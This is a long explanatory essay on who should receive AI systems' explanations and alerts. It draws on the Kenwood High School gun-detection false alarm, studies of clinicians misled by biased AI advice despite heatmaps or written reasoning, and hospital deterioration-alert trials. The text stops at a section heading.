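# Who should receive an AI system's explanations, and who should act on them

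## What an explanation is for, and who can be given it

Many AI systems accompany a decision with something presented as the reason for it. A program that reads X-rays may highlight the part of the image that weighed most in its diagnosis, a credit model may list the factors that lowered a score, and a language model may write pages of working before it answers. All of these are called explanations. Computer scientists who study how to produce them call their field explainable AI, and much of its literature concerns technique. Technique does not determine who receives the explanation or whether that person can do anything about the decision, so an organisation that installs such a system must choose.

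People want explanations for different purposes. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audience by what each group knows and wants. Developers want to find faults in the model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, have a decision to make, and they know their field well but the technology poorly. Validators, such as auditors, check for fairness and compliance. Subjects, the patients and customers whom the decision concerns, tend to know little about the field or the technology and may want to contest the decision. This scheme is a design proposal, not a finding, and it doesn't include programs among the readers of explanations.

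When an explanation is meant to help catch a wrong decision before it does harm, four recipients matter most. The end user, such as a doctor or programmer, works directly with the output. The affected person is the one the decision is about. Oversight staff are assigned to watch the outputs and step in. An automated monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads the outputs or the reasons and flags, blocks or passes them.

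### One false alarm at a school

On 20 October 2025 an AI system flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system, made by the Virginia security company Omnilert, searches footage from ordinary school cameras for objects that resemble firearms. The object was a Doritos bag in the hand of Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating the chips after football practice. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet.

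The alert included an image, a short video and the camera's location as its explanation. Oversight staff received it first. Omnilert's monitoring team thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it. The school district's safety department, which can validate or cancel alerts, then took it up. According to a joint statement from the district and the police, reproduced in the *East County Times* article *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it.

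The school's principal, who was the closest to an end user in this case, had received the same alert. Under the district's procedure, administrators get alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the link on a phone, paused the video, enlarged the image and at 7:17 reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that zooming in on the picture could cause a user to miss the cancellation message, The Banner reported in November.

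Allen, the affected person, saw the image only after the search. "In no sort of way did that look like a gun," he said. An Omnilert spokesperson, who knew what the image showed, said most people would still see a gun in it. No separate automated monitor appears in the published accounts. A second program that checked the footage before the alert went out might have blocked it or made the same mistake.

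This case separates three jobs that talk of "keeping a human in the loop" tends to treat as one: receiving the reasons, judging them, and having the authority to act on them. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Three of them judged it and had the authority to cancel it. The principal's formal job was only to receive it, but in practice a phone call from the principal was enough to start an armed response. Allen was better placed than anyone to judge the image but had no way to act on his judgement.

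Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends its alerts only to the security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety told The Banner, adding that the district had had no false positives. This is one official's account of a much smaller district, so it cannot show that alerting fewer people prevents errors. But districts can evidently choose who receives alerts, and the inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people do.

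### The chance that someone catches an error

A simple model makes the comparison between recipients more exact. For somebody to catch a wrong decision, four things have to happen in order: a signal reaches a person, the person looks at it, the person recognises the error, and the person can and does act in time. If each chance is taken among the cases that survived the step before, the chance of catching the error is their product:

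P(caught) = P(signal) × P(look) × P(recognise) × P(act)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. In one arrangement, every decision goes to its end user with an explanation, and the user can overrule the decision. In the other, an automated monitor checks all the decisions and sends the suspicious ones to oversight staff.

| Wrong decisions remaining after each step | Explanation to end user | Monitor's flag to oversight staff |
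|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| A signal reaches someone | 50 (100%) | 30 (60%) |
| They look | 15 (30%) | 27 (90%) |
| They recognise the error | 6 (40%) | 18.9 (70%) |
| They act in time | 6 (100%) | 15.1 (80%) |

The users catch 6 of the 50 errors and the staff about 15, even though no single step in the staff's column is bad. The users would catch 12 if better explanations let them recognise 80% of the errors they looked at, and 20 if they looked at every explanation but recognised errors no better than before. However diligent the staff become, they cannot catch more than the 30 errors that the monitor flags, because nothing brings the other 20 to their attention.

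The monitor also flags some correct decisions. If it flags 5% of the 950 correct ones, it adds 47.5 false flags to the 30 true ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real problems, is then 30 out of 77.5, or about 39%. Its sensitivity, the share of real problems that it flags, is still 60%. Staff who read 90% of the flags read about 70 to catch 15 errors, or fewer than five flags per error. The users open 300 explanations to catch 6 errors, or 50 per error.

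That advantage depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 5 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same monitor would raise 3 true flags and about 50 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall below 6%. If the underlying system improves and the monitor doesn't, the monitor's flags become less worth reading.

An organisation also can't add the totals from the two arrangements together. If users and staff worked independently, they would catch some of the same errors, so the combined total would be about 19, not 21. They would catch even fewer if each group checked less carefully because the other was also checking, an effect that experiments on shared checking have tried to measure.

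The multiplication is sound as long as all four figures come from the same setting. It becomes unreliable when the recognition rate comes from a laboratory, where participants were told to look, and the looking rate comes from a busy ward. The model also leaves out two kinds of harm. First, if staff read about 43 false flags and wrongly reverse a tenth of them, they create about four new errors. Second, the model counts a caught error as resolved, but an error can return. At Kenwood, the right people caught the error within two minutes, and it came back eleven minutes later through someone who had the picture and had missed the cancellation.

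### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without enough checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition from psychology, in which a person uses the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The paper points out that this bias grows most easily around a system that works well, since it is then rational to attend to other things. After a long period without bad consequences, people can develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

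The absence of a flag matters because staff may infer from it that a decision is sound. In the worked example, staff who make that inference will be right 98% of the time, but they will let all 20 unflagged errors pass.

Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring alerts after receiving too many, most of them false. It could lower the 90% reading rate assumed above. If that rate fell to 36%, the staff would catch 6 errors, no more than the users did, even though the monitor was as accurate as before.

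People who receive an AI system's alerts may find that very few require notifying the police, as the Baltimore County figures show. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Of the alerts that still reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) rightly warns against reading this as a 99% error rate, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

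The principal took the message seriously, studied it and passed it on. This looks closer to automation bias than to alert fatigue, which leads people to ignore alerts. But a trained monitoring team had also found the picture convincing, and one incident is not enough to tell which habit, if either, was at work.

Sending people everything does not correct either habit. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study consisted of four design workshops, so it is better evidence of how the work feels than of how many errors such checkers miss.

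### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions a person must meet for their oversight to reduce risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide this, and neither does an objection that nobody considers. They call these "pseudo-options". The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which a person can lose through exhaustion or a job too dull to hold a normal person's attention. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. A hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and check the software for unfairness may have conflicting intentions.

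On their account, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer who has power, knowledge and self-control but does not care is responsible but ineffective. Caring a great deal does not make an overseer responsible or effective if they have no power.

Sterz and colleagues list understandable systems among the things that improve epistemic access, but not among the sources of causal power, which are options to intervene, training and expertise. So a better explanation does not make a person who cannot stop the decision any more effective. Making overseers answerable for their conduct may make them more attentive, but it may also lead them to leave a bad output alone if overruling it means filing a report that they would struggle to justify.

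The conditions are somewhat circular. They require "sufficient" knowledge and "sufficient" power, and Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things. But the obvious way to tell whether an overseer's knowledge was sufficient is to count the errors that got past the overseer.

A later framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), instead judges human oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. The framework resulted from a summer 2025 meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene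 when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it.

Oversight must be deliberate, which for Gaube and colleagues means that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. A principal whom the district only keeps informed is not an overseer in this sense. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, notes that a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot is not an overseer either. An automated monitor is a tool that supports oversight. If it blocks outputs with no person involved, it may be a good safeguard, but it is not human oversight.

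The framework attaches these duties to roles, and one person may hold several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic program and corrects its report on a patient is both a user and an overseer. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight. They distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which developers or technicians watch results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. An explanation of a single case suits the radiologist but is of little use to a technician looking for a slow decline in accuracy, who needs to see thousands of cases together.

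Their preconditions for success follow much the same sequence as the four chances in the model. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and then be capable of intervening. Intervention must also be feasible in the circumstances.

### Where responsibility goes

At Kenwood the software flagged an object, a vendor's team forwarded the alert, a safety office cancelled it, a principal revived it, a school officer phoned, and other officers drew their guns. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands". He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

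The parties' statements after the incident fit the description. Omnilert said its system had worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. The school district talked about making sure staff followed the established protocols. In November 2026 four students sued. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants on its page *Omnilert* as the company, the county, the board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students' claims are allegations, and no court has yet divided the blame.

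On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can each be fully responsible for the same risk, provided each had the power, the knowledge and the self-control. A gap in responsibility opens when an organisation splits those conditions between people. The safety office knew there was no gun, but the officers on their way to the school, who had the power to stop, did not know. Giving explanations to one party and authority to another creates this gap by design, unless something reliable connects the two.

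Blame may also fall on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she called the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Gaube and colleagues apply this warning to AI oversight. They argue that an organisation that appoints overseers without giving them any real means of preventing harm gains an illusion of control and has a scapegoat when something fails.

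The principal at Kenwood seems to have been answering in part for other people's design. The district first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with central security staff. The inspector general could not verify that administrators had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance logs. The inspector general also found fault with how the alerts displayed cancellations. But the principal did have real power over what happened next, and could have settled the matter by calling the safety office.

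People seem to notice when their role gives them no control. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. An organisation can still name such a person as responsible, but it should not expect them to feel or work as though the outcome were theirs.

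## Doctors who are shown the reasons for an AI diagnosis

A doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis and the reasons for it, then decides what is wrong with the patient, is the end user, the recipient of the explanation and the person with authority to act. The doctor should then catch a wrong diagnosis unless they don't look at the reasons, or look and don't recognise the error. The US Food and Drug Administration has encouraged this checking by asking developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it.

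### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested the idea in a randomised experiment that the medical journal *JAMA* published in December 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the oxygen or carbon dioxide in the blood at safe levels. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways. Without AI help, they got 73% of the judgements right.

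Each clinician assessed nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two had no AI input, the next six included an AI prediction, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions were systematically biased, as noted in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

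| Change from the 73% baseline, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven lost points of accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though the researchers had tried to make the bias obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice such heatmaps and stop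 relying on the predictions.

### Why an irrelevant highlight did not lead to rejection

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not how the model interpreted them. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age, and that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were also younger than average for the profession, and other specialists might have read the images better.

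A clinician who works all this out knows that the model is unreliable, but still has to diagnose the patient with the model's answer on the screen. The diagnosis is hard, and unaided clinicians got it wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Clinicians can have a good reason to discount a strange heatmap. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction. They can change when the image changes slightly, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A clinician who knows this may blame the heatmap and still accept the prediction. We can't tell from Jabbour's experiment how many participants did this.

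Some doctors may not look at the explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had 19 intensive-care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulation suite while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. The doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A large screen then displayed recommended doses, some deliberately unsafe, alongside four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could change their prescriptions.

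The doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in the unsafe scenarios and 75 times in the safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. So the doctors noticed something odd about unsafe advice, but there is no good evidence that they turned to the explanations to find out what. They may not have needed to, since an intensive-care doctor can recognise a dangerous dose without reading the reasons for it.

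Asking doctors whether explanations help is a poor substitute for watching doctors use them. The participants rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings did not correlate with where they looked. They gave their lowest rating, 1.4, to examples from the system's training data, even though these drew the most attention relative to their size on the screen.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

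Accuracy dropped more in breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

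On images with a correct suggestion, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. On images with a wrong suggestion, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience therefore mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced group had only five members. These figures compare two sets of images, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

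The radiologists could also view a heatmap, according to a figure in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The heatmap plainly did not protect them, but the experiment did not vary whether they could view it. Some of the same researchers then varied the explanations in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). One group of radiologists saw only a suggested score, a second also saw a heatmap, and a third saw both and a chart of factors such as tissue density and the patient's age. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Across the whole project, which also tested the effect of videos about AI's strengths and weaknesses, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

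The software recorded what the radiologists opened. They consulted the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, most often before they looked at the suggestion. They viewed the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. So they mostly overlooked the chart, but they had trouble recognising the error even when they looked at the heatmap. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that people under pressure may use explanations selectively, to justify an answer they already favour, and that the mere presence of a sophisticated display can make advice seem sound.

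This is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it first appears. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand to mark the most likely site of disease, so they did not show any faulty reasoning behind the wrong suggestions. The project also split its 92 radiologists into seven groups of about 13, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But a study that compared the same doctors with and without heatmaps also found little benefit from them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but this further gain was not significant.

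An explanation can't help a doctor find a disease that the AI has missed, because there is no finding to explain. Sánchez reports a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately filled it with errors, but the drop is what one would expect if readers took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

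### Expertise, training and the source of the advice

Experience also protected doctors from the AI's errors in other experiments, but the amount of protection varied. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

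Highlighted text produced a similar split. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines behaviours in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis by counting the criteria met. When its suggestion was wrong, trainees never reached the right diagnosis, even though they could see exactly which sentences the software had relied on. Fully trained clinicians reached it two-thirds of the time. These results come from a small number of decisions, as the study had 21 participants with two AI-assisted cases each.

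Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether the physicians given flawed advice would have done worse without it.

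Doctors can also be misled by wrong advice that they believe comes from a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice harmed diagnoses about equally under either label. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as poorer in quality, but it influenced their diagnoses no less. About 28% of the radiologists, and 42% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine, gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians resisted it both times.

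This makes it less likely that excessive faith in computers explains the results. Doctors can anchor on any confident answer and then look for signs that fit it. The paper adds that physicians usually ask a colleague's opinion after reviewing a case themselves, whereas software can present its opinion before they begin.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the evidence before they can take a shortcut. The doctor's own judgement should then serve as the anchor, and a disagreement with the AI should prompt a second look.

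In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that gradually failed. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI gave a verdict without reasons, beside two visual displays of the sound. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict first. The other half answered before seeing the verdict and could then change their answer.

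Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have followed it 42% of the time. Anyone who had recognised the pattern could have scored 100% by reversing every verdict. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

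Answering before seeing the AI's verdict did not help. In the last block, people who answered first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the verdict at the outset. Scores varied too widely within each group of 24 to conclude that forming a view first does harm. Among those who answered first, initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but people gave up some of their correct answers after seeing the AI's verdict.

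Participants' confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though only the AI was getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that, after repeated disagreements with a system advertised as 96% accurate, participants may have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. Getting a doctor's independent opinion first therefore doesn't ensure that the doctor will stand by it.

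The trial is a limited guide to hospital practice. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and none of the participants could examine patients or consult records. Real systems seldom decline to zero in 40 cases. The AI also gave no reasons, so the trial did not test whether combining an explanation with an initial independent judgement would do better.

### Reasons written by language models

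A language model's output can include written reasons or citations to published sources, so a doctor doesn't have to guess what a highlighted bone means. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. They tested it with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own.

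The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been wrong and the system was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. So they were using the citations, which was sensible because the system was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others.

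The same habit hurt them when the system was wrong, even though they had all formed a view first. Physicians who had begun with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the system's mistake, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. A doctor can carefully check whether a source supports an answer without checking whether the answer fits the patient. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the hardest questions may have produced both persuasive sources and hesitant doctors.

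The best case for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave the others a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of how it reached its diagnosis. The step-by-step account raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over the brief answer. Neither the brief answer nor the list produced a significant gain over no help.

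Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when the model gave a step-by-step account, and between 25% and 31% of the time when it gave a brief answer. When the model gave a five-item list and the first diagnosis was wrong, they followed it between 63% and 80% of the time. This is a good reason to avoid the list, but it doesn't show that seeing the full reasoning helped radiologists catch more errors than seeing no reasoning.

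Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it answered briefly. Step-by-step explanations still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but they had no significant effect when the researchers kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison may be too strict, because it discards the cases in which the format most affected the model's accuracy. The experiment is fair evidence that a written explanation can improve diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it does so by helping doctors catch mistakes.

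Doctors can also err by rejecting good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why access to the model helped the physicians so little. Making doctors more suspicious of AI in general would not solve this problem and might make it worse.

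### From written cases to real patients

Sánchez objects that the AI in experiments such as the mammogram study makes far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that participants' mistakes have no consequences for patients. The error rate greatly affects the total harm. In Jabbour's experiment, half the AI predictions were biased. If the same gains and losses held when one prediction in 20 was biased, clinicians with heatmaps would be about 3.7 points more accurate than clinicians without AI. The gains and losses would cancel out if about a third of predictions were biased. A large Swedish screening trial gives some support to the optimistic view, since radiologists found more cancers when they used AI.

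But a lower error rate does not make doctors better at recognising the AI's errors, and it could make them worse if they learn to check less carefully. An average error rate can also hide which patients the errors affect. The model that associated old age with pneumonia would consistently misdiagnose the same kind of patient.

The effect of motivation is harder to judge. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful, and can examine the patient again or ask a colleague. But the doctor may also be tired, interrupted and short of time, unlike most participants in an online survey. These experiments therefore show that wrong advice can mislead doctors even when they see the reasons for it, but they do not reliably estimate how often this harms patients.

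Doctors carry much of the responsibility when they use an AI diagnosis. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for a misdiagnosis, while a doctor who rejects a correct one may be liable for ignoring available information. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Mingels and Penders (2026) interviewed Dutch clinicians, who wanted guidance on what to do with an AI's output more than technical detail about it, and who reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with the AI's errors.

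Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight implies that a doctor who is shown the reasons for an AI diagnosis has causal power but may lack the knowledge that responsibility also requires. Doctors cannot get some of that knowledge by seeing one patient at a time, because a biased prediction about one 85-year-old looks much like a correct one. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the accountability, since they can compare results across many patients and notice when a system begins to fail.

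## Hospital deterioration alerts sent to ward staff, response teams or remote nurses

A patient on a general hospital ward can get worse for hours before anyone acts. Many hospitals run software that reads the electronic health record, estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating, and sends an alert when the risk crosses a threshold. This software monitors patients, whereas a diagnostic program gives doctors an answer to check. Hospitals use the alerts mainly to catch human errors, such as failing to follow up on a patient's falling blood pressure. The software itself can err by raising false alarms or missing patients who are deteriorating.

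Hospitals have sent deterioration alerts to the nurse in charge of a ward, an emergency team, remote nurses and everyone treating the patient. This variety is the closest thing to a test of how much the recipient matters, but it is a poor test of explanations because most of these systems send a score with few or no reasons.

### Two trials at one hospital

Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a 1,250-bed teaching hospital in St. Louis, tried sending alerts from essentially the same algorithm to two different recipients. The algorithm combined 36 kinds of data, including breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure, to predict which ward patients would need transfer to an intensive care unit (ICU).

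Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration*, randomly chose four of eight medical wards to receive alerts during 2011. On those wards, the software paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. The nurse had instructions to assess the patient and phone the responsible physician, or to call the hospital's rapid response team if the patient was already clearly deteriorating. On the other four wards, the software stored its alerts without sending them.

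Two years later, in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) sent the alerts straight to the rapid response team, made up of a nurse, a resident doctor and a respiratory therapist. They randomly assigned 571 flagged patients to have their alerts either sent to the team's nurse or hidden from all staff. The nurse had no other clinical duties and was supposed to respond within 20 minutes. The team could order tests, start treatment or move the patient to the ICU.

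| Flagged patients | Charge nurse paged, 2011 | Alert withheld, 2011 | Response team alerted, 2013 | Alert withheld, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,194 | 1,159 | 286 | 285 |
| Transferred to ICU | 16% | 14% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 11% | 10% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Median stay, in days | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

Only the difference in length of stay in the second trial was statistically significant. This is modest evidence, because length of stay was a secondary outcome and the primary outcome, ICU transfer, did not change.

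The algorithm was not obviously the problem in the first trial, where 15.2% of flagged patients went to the ICU, compared with 2.9% of the others, and half of the alerts for ICU patients came more than a day before the transfer. But the charge nurse still had to phone someone with the authority to change the treatment, and Bailey and colleagues did not check whether these calls were made. If charge nurses made few of them, patients on the two sets of wards would have received nearly the same care. The trial therefore can't show whether the alerts were useless or were useful but not passed on.

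Sending the alert to the response team removed that step, but it changed patients' care less than one might expect. The team's nurse called the physician about 28.7% of patients in the alert group. The figure was 19.6% for patients whose alerts stayed hidden, because ward staff could still call the team themselves. Ward staff had also become much more willing to do so by the second trial, with calls from the eight wards rising from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012.

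The second trial was also small. Kollef and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in ICU transfers from 20% to 12%, a large effect to expect from a text message. Their result for deaths is compatible with effects ranging from a halving of the odds to a 76% increase. They also acknowledge that ICU transfer is a questionable measure of failure, because moving a deteriorating patient to the ICU may be the right response.

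### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, put more people between the alert and the decision. Its Advance Alert Monitor calculates a risk score for ward patients every hour. At two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that Kaiser hid the scores from staff at the other 19 hospitals to limit alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses watched for alerts remotely instead.

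When a score crosses the threshold, a remote nurse reviews the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital if the chart confirms signs of decline. The response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician. The physician decides whether to begin a rescue protocol (which can include a move to the ICU), request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. Afterwards, the remote nurse checks that the follow-up happened.

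AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) also reports that response nurses must act on an alert and document what they did within three hours, and that they have consistently done so more than 90% of the time. At Kaiser, a particular nurse has a deadline and a colleague who checks, whereas at Barnes-Jewish nobody knew whether the charge nurse had phoned.

The remote nurse also explains why the patient may be in danger, which a score alone does not show. According to AHRQ, the remote nurse tells the response nurse about important findings from the chart, and the two review the alert together.

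Kaiser introduced the system one hospital or a few at a time from August 2016, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospitals that had it with those still waiting. They examined 15,487 hospitalisations in which an alert led to a response and 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert had the system been running. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second had died. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, trends over time and other factors, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If the programme caused the whole difference, it prevented about 520 deaths a year.

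### How the threshold limits every recipient

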